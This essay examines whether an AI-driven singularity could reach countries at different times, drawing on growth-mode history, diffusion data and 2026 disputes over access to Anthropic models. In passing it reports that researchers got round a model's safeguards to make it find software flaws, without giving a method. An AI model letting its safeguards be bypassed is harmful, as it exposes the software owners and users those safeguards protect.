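# Can a Singularity Arrive Unevenly? Countries That Pass the Threshold at Different Times

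## What would it mean for one country to pass the threshold before another?

A technological singularity is a change to a much faster pace of economic growth and invention. Most people who expect one expect it to come from artificial intelligence (AI) that can do nearly all human work. Countries might enter it at different times, although writers often treat it as one event that happens to the whole world at once. Countries have their own power grids, laws, wages and armies, and very few of them host a company that builds frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time. So one country (the leader) might pass the threshold, the point where the faster pace begins, while others (the followers) still grow at the old pace. The lag is the time between the leader reaching a stage and a follower reaching the same stage. People use the word "singularity" for several sorts of change,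 and how much a given lag matters depends on which one occurs.

### The senses of "singularity"

In a 2007 note for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people were lumping separate ideas together under the word "singularity." He credited the word to Vernor Vinge, who meant a horizon beyond which prediction fails, since nobody can foresee what a much smarter mind will do. That meaning is of little use for describing differences between countries, but three others are more useful.

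One possible threshold is a new growth mode, a long period in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady interval. In this usage, which comes mainly from the economist Robin Hanson, a singularity is the switch from one mode to a much faster one. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a popular article in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson stresses that machines matching people at most important mental tasks would be enough to cause the switch, because factories can produce such workers far faster than parents and schools can. The machines would not have to keep becoming more intelligent.

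The second is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI designs better AI, which in turn designs still better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three such loops. AI can write better AI software, where the main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new model. It can design better chips, which take many months to reach the factories. And AI with robots can build more chip factories, which takes years. Progress in a loop speeds up only if doubling the research effort more than doubles the output. For software, the paper cites an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of effort, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, so progress could either slow down or speed up. It puts the chance that software progress alone would accelerate at about 50%, leaving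 aside obstacles such as regulation.

An intelligence explosion is a claim about what AI can do, and output might follow only slowly. The third sense is about output itself: superexponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) illustrates it with the curve

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the economy's starting size and k a constant. The growth rate on this curve is always k times the economy's current size. If an economy of size 1 grows at 3% a year, then at size 2 it grows at 6% and at size 4 at 12%. After 33 years the formula gives infinity, so it can only describe a stretch of the path before physical limits bite. Ordinary exponential growth has no such feature: two countries growing at the same steady 3% keep the same relative size for ever. Forethought concedes that most economists do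 not expect AI to speed growth up much at all. For those who do, Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, offers a yardstick, world output growing by more than 30% a year, which means doubling in under three years.

Arguments about uneven arrival use different senses of "singularity", and a conclusion that holds under one may fail under another. The growth-mode sense is enough for comparisons with the spread of farming and industry, and for questions about what a fast and a slow economy would trade. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), which models what poor countries lose by a delay, also uses a growth mode. In its model, growth in a fully automated economy settles near 18% a year, and "the singularity" refers to a separate future in which the boost keeps growing. Whether imitators could keep up with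 a leading AI project, and whether a lead could bring military domination, are mostly questions about an intelligence explosion. Forethought's case that one country might end up with nearly all of world output requires the superexponential curve. Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, an essay on countries that live beside a faster one, does not depend on a particular curve. It assumes that AI progress continues, that American developers take most of the gains, and that the end point is a radical transformation.

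### Hanson's growth modes

The growth-mode sense is the one with a historical record. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) starts with estimates of world product (the value of everything people produce) by the economic historian Brad De Long, who based them largely on population figures. Hanson substituted newer population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC and looked for simple curves that fit the resulting 54 points, which go back two million years.

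Two curves fit well. The simpler one is a sum of four exponentials. The one Hanson prefers blends three exponentials. It combines an old mode x and a new mode y by the formula (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a), which economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. The exponent a sets how sharply the new mode takes over. At a = 1 the two modes add up, and as a becomes very large, the economy jumps at once to whichever mode is bigger. The best fit has a = 2.4 for the switch from hunting to farming and a = 0.094 for the switch to industry, so farming displaced hunting sharply, while industry blended in slowly alongside farming.

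| Growth mode | Sum of exponentials: start, doubling time | CES blend: start, doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2,000,000 BC, 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC, 224,000 years |
| Farming | 4700 BC, 860 years | 4856 BC, 909 years |
| Unnamed bridge | 1730, 58 years | none |
| Industry | 1903, 15 years | 2020, 6.3 years |

"Start" here means the date at which a mode became the largest part of the total. For industry, the same data give 1903 on one curve and 2020 on the other. The later date follows from the gradual blend between modes, in which growth speeds up visibly long before the new part of the economy becomes larger than the old. The last switch is hard to date even for the whole world and with the figures already available, so a single date for one country's passage through the next switch deserves some suspicion.

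Hanson's forecast assumes that the next switch would multiply the growth rate about as much as earlier switches did. In the CES blend, each switch cut the doubling time by a factor of roughly 150 to 240. Dividing 6.3 years by that factor gives an economy that doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The switch itself would be short. In Hanson's sample path, the speed-up first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BC to 2040. In the IEEE Spectrum article, output is doubling annually within three years of the first clear departure from trend. *Outside View of Singularity*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, puts the transition at "a few years at most".

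These numbers rest on only three past ratios, and one of those compares the hunting economy with the growth of animal brains, which is not an economy. They also depend heavily on the choice of curve. The sum of exponentials gives a next doubling time anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years. Hanson tested the method by fitting both curves only to data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that world product would rise 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES blend predicted 22-fold, mainly because it put the arrival of industry at 2060. Hanson concluded that the timing estimates are less reliable than the growth rates. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern, but judges that continuous acceleration, the rival reading of the same history, also leads to very fast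 growth this century.

Hanson's series is a world total, so it cannot show which country would go first, but it does show why going second might matter more than it used to. Suppose a follower traces exactly the leader's path, L years late, and both economies double every D years. The leader's economy is then 2^(L/D) times the size of the follower's. With today's doubling time of about 15 years, a two-year lag makes the leader about 10% larger. With a doubling time of one year, the same lag makes it four times as large, and with a doubling time of one month, almost 17 million times. The last figure assumes no trade or copying between the two economies, and much of either would shrink it, but it does explain why people who expect very fast growth worry about lags that would once have been trivial.

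### Three dates for each country

A country can pass the threshold in at least three ways, which need not happen together. It may become able to build the AI itself. It may get permission to use AI that somebody else built. Or its economy may come to run largely on AI, with machines doing most of the tasks people now do for pay.

A country can lead in building AI without leading in its use. The United States builds most of the leading models, yet Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) ranked it 21st in the world by use, with 31.3% of working-age people using AI in the first quarter of the year. The United Arab Emirates came first with 70.1%. But the number of users is a poor measure of how much of an economy runs on AI. Coefficient Giving's essay mentions a friend in Benin who uses ChatGPT all the time, partly for tips on trading cryptocurrency. Such a person counts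 the same in these statistics as the manager of a fully automated factory.

Access can also lag behind building because those who control a model decide to limit who can use it. Leicht recounts that when Anthropic gave selected organisations early use of its Mythos model in April 2026, the first list included no firms or governments from outside the United States, and that by late May a handful of American firms had a two-month head start. A country that depends on rented AI can also lose access after passing the access date. Leicht describes the US government using export controls that effectively cut off the rest of the world from another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.

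The order in which countries pass the threshold can depend on which event counts as passing it. In a hypothetical case, country A builds AI able to do nearly all human work in year 0. Country B rents access in year 1, but its firms are slow to reorganise, and its economy doesn't run largely on AI until year 8. A refuses country C access until year 5. While it waits, C lays cables, trains managers and rewrites its laws, and it deploys the AI across its economy by year 7. Licensing disputes and strikes at home delay A, which reaches the same point in year 9.

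| Country | Can build the AI | May use the AI | Economy largely runs on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | year 0 | year 0 | year 9 |
| B | never | year 1 | year 8 |
| C | never | year 5 | year 7 |

Judged by building date, A passed the threshold first and B and C never passed it. The order is A, B, C by access and C, B, A by deployment. The order need not reverse like this, and A would have led on all three measures if it had settled its strikes and deployed in year 4. The gap between two countries also depends on the measure, since B is one year behind A in access but one year ahead in deployment.

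Which date to use depends on the question. The deployment date matters more for growth, since a contract alone gives B's output little reason to surge between years 1 and 8. The building date matters more for power. In year 3, A's economy may look ordinary, yet A decides whether C gets the technology, can charge B for it, and can use the AI militarily long before its own shops and hospitals have changed. The speed of the transition also matters. If switching to a new growth mode takes about six years, as in Hanson's sample path, a follower that deploys eight years after the leader will start its switch after the leader has finished.

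### Local and global takeoff

AI forecasters call the period of rapid change the takeoff and distinguish two kinds. In a local takeoff, one project, company or country gets far ahead of everyone else. At the extreme, it gains what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. In a global takeoff, improvements spread among many groups and the whole trading world speeds up together, though some participants are somewhat ahead of others.

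This distinction is separate from speed. Hanson expects an economy that doubles in weeks, but he still expects the takeoff to be broadly shared, partly because, he argues, first movers have gained less with each past switch. Yudkowsky, who has long debated Hanson, expects a single AI system to leave the rest of the world behind.

Whether a takeoff is local or global also depends on the unit being compared. If fifty American companies advance rapidly at the same pace while firms elsewhere stand still, the takeoff looks global from inside the American economy but local from Brazil. Forethought argues that when countries trade extensively, the trading bloc speeds up as a unit, so a takeoff might be local to a group of allies.

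Davidson and colleagues argue that how power is distributed between countries depends on the kind of intelligence explosion. If better software is enough, the explosion would most likely happen in the United States, where most AI chips and frontier developers are, and power could become concentrated in one country or even one company. If progress also needs better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would matter too, because the chip supply chain runs through them. If it needs many more chip factories, with the mines, power stations and construction to support them, China and the Gulf states are more likely to play a large part. This judgement is based on which countries hold each input today, and a slow explosion would give countries time to change that.

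In an in-between case, the change could begin in some regions first, like bubbles in water coming to the boil. This is only an image, with no model or data behind it. In a heated pan, the early bubbles form at hot spots on the bottom, rise into cooler water and collapse, warming the water around them. Later, when all the water is near boiling, the bubbles survive and grow. Like the early bubbles, a leading country whose inventions leaked abroad would lose its lead by speeding up its neighbours. The comparison fails for policy, since a government can try to keep its inventions from spreading by controlling exports or refusing access.

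## How unevenly did farming and industry spread?

The world economy has switched to a faster growth mode before, and some places switched long before others. Farming and industry are the two switches with good evidence from many separate places, so they are the closest thing to data on how far apart in time countries might pass the next threshold, and on what happens to those that pass it late.

### Farming

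People in the Near East domesticated plants and animals some 11,000 years ago, and farming reached much of central Europe by 7,500 years ago, according to a genetic study quoted in Discover Magazine's *The introduction of farming & new genes to Europe*. Farming reached Britain about 6,500 years ago, around 4,500 years after it began in the Near East, according to the rough chronology in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, a post on a history blog. In Hanson's series, the farming economy doubled about every 900 years. If the earliest farmers' economy already grew at that pace, it could have doubled five times, to 32 times its starting size, before anyone farmed in Britain.

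Much of this spread happened because farmers moved. The genetic study compared mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers, from the skeletons of late hunter-gatherers, from early farmers and from modern Europeans. The three groups differed too much for each to have descended only from the one before, and 82% of the hunter-gatherers had types that are relatively rare in central Europe today. The farmers mixed with the locals rather than replacing them outright. Science News' *Ancient European farmers and foragers hooked up big time* reports that a team led by the geneticist Mark Lipson found that the two populations increasingly had children together from around 8,000 to nearly 4,000 years ago, and that the mixing varied by region. According to Scientific American's *When the First Farmers Arrived in Europe, Inequality Evolved*, though, fields replaced forests, and the hunter-gatherers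 ended up at the margins of both the land and the society.

In Europe, farmers often took over the land of hunting bands, and some of the hunters' descendants became farmers by joining them. Calling this a "lag" is a little misleading, because the word suggests that the same bands eventually passed the threshold themselves, a few thousand years late.

### Industry

Industry spread in a few lifetimes. The people it reached late mostly stayed in their homelands, but their incomes fell behind. Income per head in Britain was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today.

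Both ratios are uncertain. The Maddison Project Database, a standard source for incomes before modern statistics, has no direct estimate for Mali before 1950. The figure for 1800 is therefore based on estimates for West Africa, which put the ratio between 4 and 6. The modern ratio uses World Bank data adjusted for local prices, and at market exchange rates it would be 45 to 50. The ratio has risen since 1800 whichever of these figures are used.

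The wider record shows the same pattern. Average income in "Western" countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) takes this comparison from the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison. His 17 Western countries include Japan, which was poor in 1820 and rich in 2000. Including Japan lowers the Western average in 1820 and keeps its later wealth out of the average for other countries, so the divergence looks somewhat larger than it would if Japan were grouped with the non-Western countries.

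The figure people cite for the leader's own gain comes from Forethought, which says Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. That cannot have happened within the decades people usually have in mind. British income per head rose by 45% between the 1760s and the 1850s, according to a paper in the American Economic Review that Hanson quotes in *Britain Was Too Small*. For Britain's share to have risen eightfold over those years, its population would have had to grow at least five and a half times, and more if output elsewhere grew, but it less than tripled. An eightfold rise is possible only over a considerably longer period, so the figure is a weak guide to how quickly a leader can pull away.

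### Arrival and use

Income ratios show that a gap opened, but not how it opened. Comin and Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries, from spinning spindles to the internet. They examined how long after its invention each technology arrived in a country and how much people used it once it was there.

They answer both from the shape of a diffusion curve. Leaving out the adjustments for income and wages, the curve is

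y(t) = b₁ + b₂t + b₃ ln(t − τ − D),

where y is the logarithm of use (tonnes of steel, say, or the number of computers), τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag in years. The logarithm on the right climbs steeply just after a technology arrives and then flattens. If one country's curve is still bending when another's has straightened out, the first country started later, and a larger D slides the whole curve to the right. The intensity of use is part of b₁, which moves the curve up or down. Comin and Mestieri express it relative to the Western average, after allowing for income, so a low value means that a country uses less of the technology than its income alone would suggest.

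This is an indirect way to date an arrival. Nobody looked up the first telephone in each country. The method assumes that the curve for a given technology bends in the same way everywhere, an assumption Comin and Mestieri could not reject for 94% of the country-technology pairs. They also set aside about a third of all pairs because the estimated lag was implausible or too imprecise. These are some of the averages that remain, with intensity converted from logarithms to percentages:

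| Technology | Invention | Average adoption lag | Average intensity (West = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 years | 75% |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 46 years | 71% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Tractors | 1892 | 57 years | 30% |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 14 years | 78% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
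| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 years | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

These lags are measured from invention, and the averages include rich countries, so the internet's six years is not the gap between rich and poor countries. Comin and Mestieri estimate that gap by fitting separate trend lines to Western countries and the rest. For a technology invented in 1820, the lines imply a typical lag of about 37 years in Western countries and 79 elsewhere, a gap of 42 years. For one invented in 1983, the lags are about 11 and 14 years, a gap of three or four years.

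While lags shrank, the gap in intensity widened. Outside the West, intensity falls by about 0.5% for each year later that a technology was invented, so the fitted value drops from 55% of the Western level for an invention of 1820 to 24% for one of 1983. This trend is much looser than the one for lags and explains only 11% of the variation because, as the table shows, the intensity for kidney transplants is close to that for the much older spindles and far above that for cars. Comin and Mestieri also considered whether intensity dropped once, around 1860, and then stayed low. A steady decline fits better statistically, but in either case poor countries use modern technologies much less than rich ones do.

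When they put both trends into a growth model, the income gap between the West and the rest grew by a factor of 2.9 between 1820 and 2000, compared with 3.9 in reality. In the model, late arrival accounts for a significant part of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and low intensity accounts for the divergence in the twentieth. They do not try to explain why intensity diverged, so the model shows how much each trend contributed more than it explains the cause. Over two centuries, late arrival has become less of a problem for poor countries, but they have still fallen behind. This bears directly on the difference between getting access to AI and running an economy on it.

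Digital technology might be breaking the pattern. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization, extends the study to 31 technologies, adding solar and wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. The economists find the same widening gap in use for inventions before 1990, though it widens more slowly. For the mobile networks, the gap vanishes or reverses, with developing countries reaching 110% of the rich-country level for 2G, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G. Fink and colleagues call this leapfrogging, meaning that poorer countries skipped landlines and went straight to mobile.

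The three network series count everyone who lives within range of a signal, even people without a phone. They therefore measure access, and everyone already agreed that the access gap was closing. The paper's own estimates for mobile phones and the internet, which come closer to measuring use, are still only 43% and 44%. Wind power is a more convincing exception. Its estimate, based on electricity generated, is 99%, although only 32 countries had usable estimates.

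Even the short modern lags would put followers far behind if economies grew much faster. If output doubled every year, a delay of three and a half years would leave an otherwise identical follower at about a tenth of the leader's size.

### Japan, South Korea and China

Some latecomers did catch up quickly. In Forethought's chart of income per head since 1945, Japan and South Korea climb most of the way to the American level, and China rises from near the bottom to about a third of it. All three grew much faster than the United States for decades. Countries that are far behind have more room for rapid growth because they can buy, copy or license existing technology, while a country at the frontier has to invent what it uses next.

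Being behind cannot be the whole explanation, though, since Mali was further behind than any of them. India could draw on the same foreign inventions, yet it stands at only about a seventh of the American level in the same chart. In the usual account, the successful countries paid for machines by exporting. Low wages let them sell manufactured goods abroad, firms spent the earnings on equipment, and better equipment let them make more valuable goods. Foreign investment generally came later. This process starts with foreigners buying goods made by low-wage workers. If robots in rich countries could sew a shirt for less than a worker in Ethiopia, a country starting now would need a different first step.

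### Hanson's outside view

On Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that first movers gained an advantage in each of four earlier transitions, but a smaller one each time: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He expects only moderate inequality from the next transition. His approach is what Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called in 1993 an outside view, which forecasts a case from how similar cases turned out. Most writing about a singularity takes the inside view, which forecasts a case by thinking through its details.

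One of his three explanations is that the first movers' descendants have had less and less time to outbreed everybody else. Suppose a head start lasts for some fixed fraction of a doubling time before others find similar innovations. At 25 years to a generation, a doubling took about 9,000 generations in the hunting era and 36 in the farming era, and it takes less than one today.

Another explanation is that people have become better at sharing information. If a group cannot pass on what it knows, its discovery can spread only if the group spreads and pushes others out. The DNA from central Europe fits this well. Japan also fits the explanation, because industry spread there without a wave of British settlers, as we would expect if knowledge had become easier to share.

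The last explanation is interdependence. Rivals who need nothing from each other can displace each other more easily than trading partners can. Here Hanson relies on the American Economic Review paper, which used a model of the whole economy to estimate how Britain would have fared with less trade. In the model, the industrial revolution looks much the same without the Americas, because Eastern Europe, the Near East and South Asia could have supplied cotton, sugar, corn and timber instead. But if a victorious France had cut Britain off from the markets of Europe, Africa and Asia, British income per head would have risen by only 5% between the 1760s and the 1850s, instead of the actual 45%. Hanson concludes in *Britain Was Too Small* that the unit of the industrial revolution was Western Europe, and that Britain started it but did not gain much relative to its neighbours.

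The simulation shows that Britain needed trade. It is less clear that it supports Hanson's conclusion, because two economies can depend on each other while one takes most of the gain. Several of the suppliers were outside Western Europe, and they depended on selling to Britain but did not grow rich along with it. According to the passage Hanson quotes, British military power even opened up the markets.

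Whether the trend exists at all also depends on which units are compared. Britain had only a small first-mover advantage over France, but the gap between the West and everyone else grew almost fourfold and lasted into the present century, which is hard to call moderate. Hanson accepts that Western Europe gained more substantially relative to outsiders, so he and his critics can agree on the facts and still disagree about the forecast. His case is stronger if "gain" means displacement, because farmers took the hunters' land for good, whereas the countries that industrialised late still exist, and some have caught up. For AI, the trend supports the view that one company or one country will not leave its trading partners far behind. It gives much less reason to think that a country outside the leading group will keep up.

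Two of the three explanations may also stop applying. Hanson says the one about generations depends on how long a generation lasts. Software can copy itself in minutes, so a great many generations could fit into each doubling even if the economy doubled every week. A reader replying under the Overcoming Bias post objected that farming and industrial methods are hard to keep secret, whereas a developer can keep an AI's code on its own server, and even put it into robots with tamper-proof hardware. Using an AI over the internet teaches a customer far less about how to build one than watching a neighbour plant wheat teaches about farming.

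The reader's objection is valid, but it applies more to building AI than to using it. A developer can hide its code and still rent the service to anyone who pays. Openness has not been enough to spread technology quickly in the past either. Tractor makers were eager to sell abroad, and the average lag was still 57 years.

### Flexible law

In *Flexible Law Wins*, Hanson still thinks the inequality that transitions cause has fallen over time, but he now says the next one will probably bring large inequalities too, and he asks which places will come out ahead. He thinks the place that invents the technology gains less than technologists assume, and that it matters more to have the other inputs the new mode needs and plenty of demand for what it makes. That favours whichever economies are prosperous and well balanced at the time.

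Hanson suggests that the speed at which a place can change its laws may matter most. Earlier transitions took about a quarter of the time the economy had previously taken to double. With today's doubling time of 15 years, he expects the next transition to take around five years. An industry that remade an economy that quickly would run into rules on nearly everything, and a place that needs many years of consultation for even a small reform would not finish before the transition ended elsewhere. Hanson favours places where new ventures can simply start, or where they can win over a few decision makers who then commit to the change. He adds that changes may come more easily where policy is local.

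Hanson gives no cases or data, so this is a hypothesis. It fits the older evidence in one respect, because Comin and Mestieri suggest that a technology could be used less intensively where interest groups capture the political system to limit it. They take no position on how much this matters compared with missing roads or scarce credit. If Hanson is right, the country that builds the best AI could be slow to put it to use, and a smaller country with few rules restricting AI could come to use it more widely.

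Hanson's proposal also contains a tension, because he wants governments to change the law quickly and to promise to keep the new law. They need to make that promise because companies won't build factories if their permits may be revoked the next year. One of his readers pointed out that keeping a change eventually becomes another kind of inflexibility. The ability to change laws quickly also makes the promise less credible, since a government that can rewrite an industry's rules in a month can rewrite them again the month after.

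## How far apart are countries in AI today?

The gap between countries in 2026 depends on which of the three dates you compare. Only two countries build AI at or near the frontier. Access is far more even. Companies sell strong models to customers in most of the world, and when the US government or a developer held back the strongest ones during the year, the known delays lasted weeks or months. Use varies widely, though no country's economy runs largely on AI yet. In 2025 the average working-age person in Israel used Claude, Anthropic's AI system, about 35 times as much as the average Nigerian did.

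### Who can build it

Leicht counts 193 countries without a frontier developer, which leaves the United States and China out of the usual total of 195. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre et al., 2026) gives the same two as examples of where frontier development happens. Leicht treats Chinese firms as fast followers, whose models come a few months behind the best American ones. If "frontier" covers only the most capable current systems, the United States is the only country with a frontier developer.

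Companies in several other countries train their own large models, including France's Mistral, South Korea's CLOVA X and Russia's GigaChat. None is at the frontier, so a country can have a working AI industry and still be a long way from building AI that could do nearly all human work.

It is hard to estimate how many months the followers trail. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, predicted that many other AI companies would have models of that class within 6 to 12 months, which would put them 8 to 14 months behind, counting from the April announcement. The forecast calls for some caution because Anthropic was urging the software industry to hurry at the time. It also names no countries, so American rivals could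 fulfil it while every foreign developer remained further behind.

In a test in June, a Chinese model found the same software flaws as Claude Fable 5, another of Anthropic's models, but the test was too easy to show how far apart the strongest models are. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, older models.

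Harder tasks do separate them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts at the British government's AI Security Institute (TNW, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). Leicht argues that in cyber security and financial trading, no level of AI may be good enough, because what one side needs depends on what the other side has. A lag of a few months would matter much more in those fields than in, say, translating a contract.

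Leicht also thinks followers will struggle to keep the lag to a few months because they are falling further behind in money and chips, but gives no figures for either.

The industries that supply AI's hardware are spread over more countries than the frontier developers are. *Mapping AI Economic Complexity* (Moon, Hwang et al., 2026) covers exports of 103 kinds of goods that the World Trade Organization classes as enabling AI, such as memory chips and the optical instruments that inspect semiconductors. It counts a country as specialised in a good if it makes up a larger share of that country's exports than of world exports. In 2023 China specialised in 66 of the goods, Japan in 64, Germany in 61, the United States in 53 and Taiwan in 52. The five largest exporters sold 55.2% of the total by value. The goods made up 12.4% of world exports but about 10.7% of American exports, so the United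 States, which has the leading developers, exports less of this equipment than its overall trade would suggest.

A country's equipment exports don't show how much computing power it has. It can't train AI on chips it has sold abroad, and many of the 103 goods also go into products unrelated to AI. Davidson and colleagues estimate that most of the world's stock of AI chips is in the United States.

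A country's ability to build AI depends partly on access to chips, and companies can rent chips in data centres abroad and use them over the internet. Even a complete map of the world's AI chips would therefore not show who can use them. Renting offered a way round US restrictions on shipping advanced chips to some countries. On 15 November 2026 the US government issued a rule meant to close that route, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule restricts sales of American AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries.

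### Who may use it

In Leicht's account of 2026, selected American firms got the best AI first, the US government arranged to see new models before the public did, and then it cut off foreigners' access. This outline is right, but several details are wrong or incomplete, and correcting them makes the gap between Americans and everyone else look smaller.

In April, Anthropic released Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Leicht calls the model Mythos 5, but that is a later model. The eleven outside partners that Anthropic named in *Project Glasswing* (2026) are all American, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic did not name the other 40 or so, and some of them may have been foreign. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and published an assessment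 in April, when the European Union had no access, according to The Decoder. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that by mid-April Anthropic was also planning to bring the model to British financial institutions.

The White House then opposed adding about 70 companies, which would have brought the total to roughly 120, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to TNW's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic disputed the shortage. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). On 2 June, after working with the government, the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements before getting the model. The foreign organisations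 in this group therefore waited at least eight weeks, which agrees with Leicht's figure of two months. Organisations in other countries waited longer.

Also on 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Leicht describes it as giving the government exclusive access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release, but the scheme is voluntary. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), from the law firm Skadden, advises developers to plan for a "potential" access period of up to 30 days. Another law firm, Alston & Bird, notes that the order disclaims any authority to make developers get a licence for their models.

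Ten days later the government demanded licences anyway, under a different power. Anthropic had released two models on 9 June, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed both under export controls. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), its letter covered every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it. An official told Axios that the department acted because another company claimed to have got round the model's safeguards. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, the company switched both models off for everybody, which it announced the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Redeploying Fable 5* later explained that the company could not reliably check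 nationality in real time. Its other models stayed on sale.

The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and customers worldwide got it back the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the intervening two weeks as work to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. The cut-off that Leicht describes did happen, but it lasted 19 days, and the American public lost Fable 5 for as long as everyone else. American organisations did, however, get Mythos 5 back first. The order also showed that Washington can withdraw a commercial model worldwide in an evening.

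| Model | Users in the United States | Users abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | selected organisations from 7 April | British government testers in April; organisations in over 15 countries after 2 June |
| Fable 5 | the public from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July | the same |
| Mythos 5 | some organisations again after government approval on 26 June | the EU's cybersecurity agency from September |
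| Mythos 5.1 | approved partners from 1 September | not the British institute before launch |

The last two rows suggest that access became more political after the summer. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had begun to decide which companies could have the newest models, a choice developers had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that it gives approvals. In September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not let the British institute test Mythos 5.1 before launch, although comparable American organisations had it. According to TNW, that was the first time a major model had bypassed the institute. The institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so the exclusion was not general. The EU's agency, ENISA, also started testing Mythos 5 in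 September, about three months after its release, when its successor already existed.

By October, security professionals could apply to Anthropic for one of three levels of access to its strongest models, including Mythos 5.1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that, as of 13 October, the American government had not published its framework for releasing models, and that it was unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A foreign firm could buy Fable 5 like anyone else and apply for the stronger cyber models, but without a published rule it could not know whether it would get the next one.

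If output doubles every 15 years, as it does today, an eight-week lag makes the leader's economy only 0.7% larger than an otherwise identical follower's. If output doubled every year, the difference would be 11%, and if it doubled every month, the leader's economy would be about three and a half times as large. These figures assume that output responds to AI on the day a country gets it, but in reality the response would take much longer. Under steady exponential growth, a lag of fixed length keeps the ratio between the two economies fixed. The ratio would rise if growth kept speeding up or the lag grew longer. Leicht worries that the effects of a permanent two-month lag could compound, but that would require growth to keep speeding up.

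### How much people use it

Countries with the same right to buy AI use very different amounts of it. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) sorted a million conversations from Claude's website by country, then divided each country's share of the conversations by its share of the working-age population (ages 15 to 64). A country scores 1 if the two shares are equal.

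Israel scored 7.0, Singapore 4.6, South Korea 3.7, the United States 3.6 and Britain 2.7. Japan and Germany each scored just under 1.9, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Appel and colleagues found that 1% more output per working-age person goes with 0.7% more use. By that rule, a country ten times as rich as another uses Claude about five times as much, so the poorer country uses it more per dollar of income. This looks better for poor countries than their record with cars and tractors, which they use less than their incomes alone would suggest.

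However, the comparison probably makes them look better than they are. Appel and colleagues calculated the 0.7% only from countries with at least 200 conversations in the sample, to avoid noisy estimates, and so left out places where hardly anybody uses Claude. The figure also covers only one company's product. The United States is close to the top of this index but only 21st in Microsoft's ranking, which counts visits to ChatGPT, DeepSeek and many other services.

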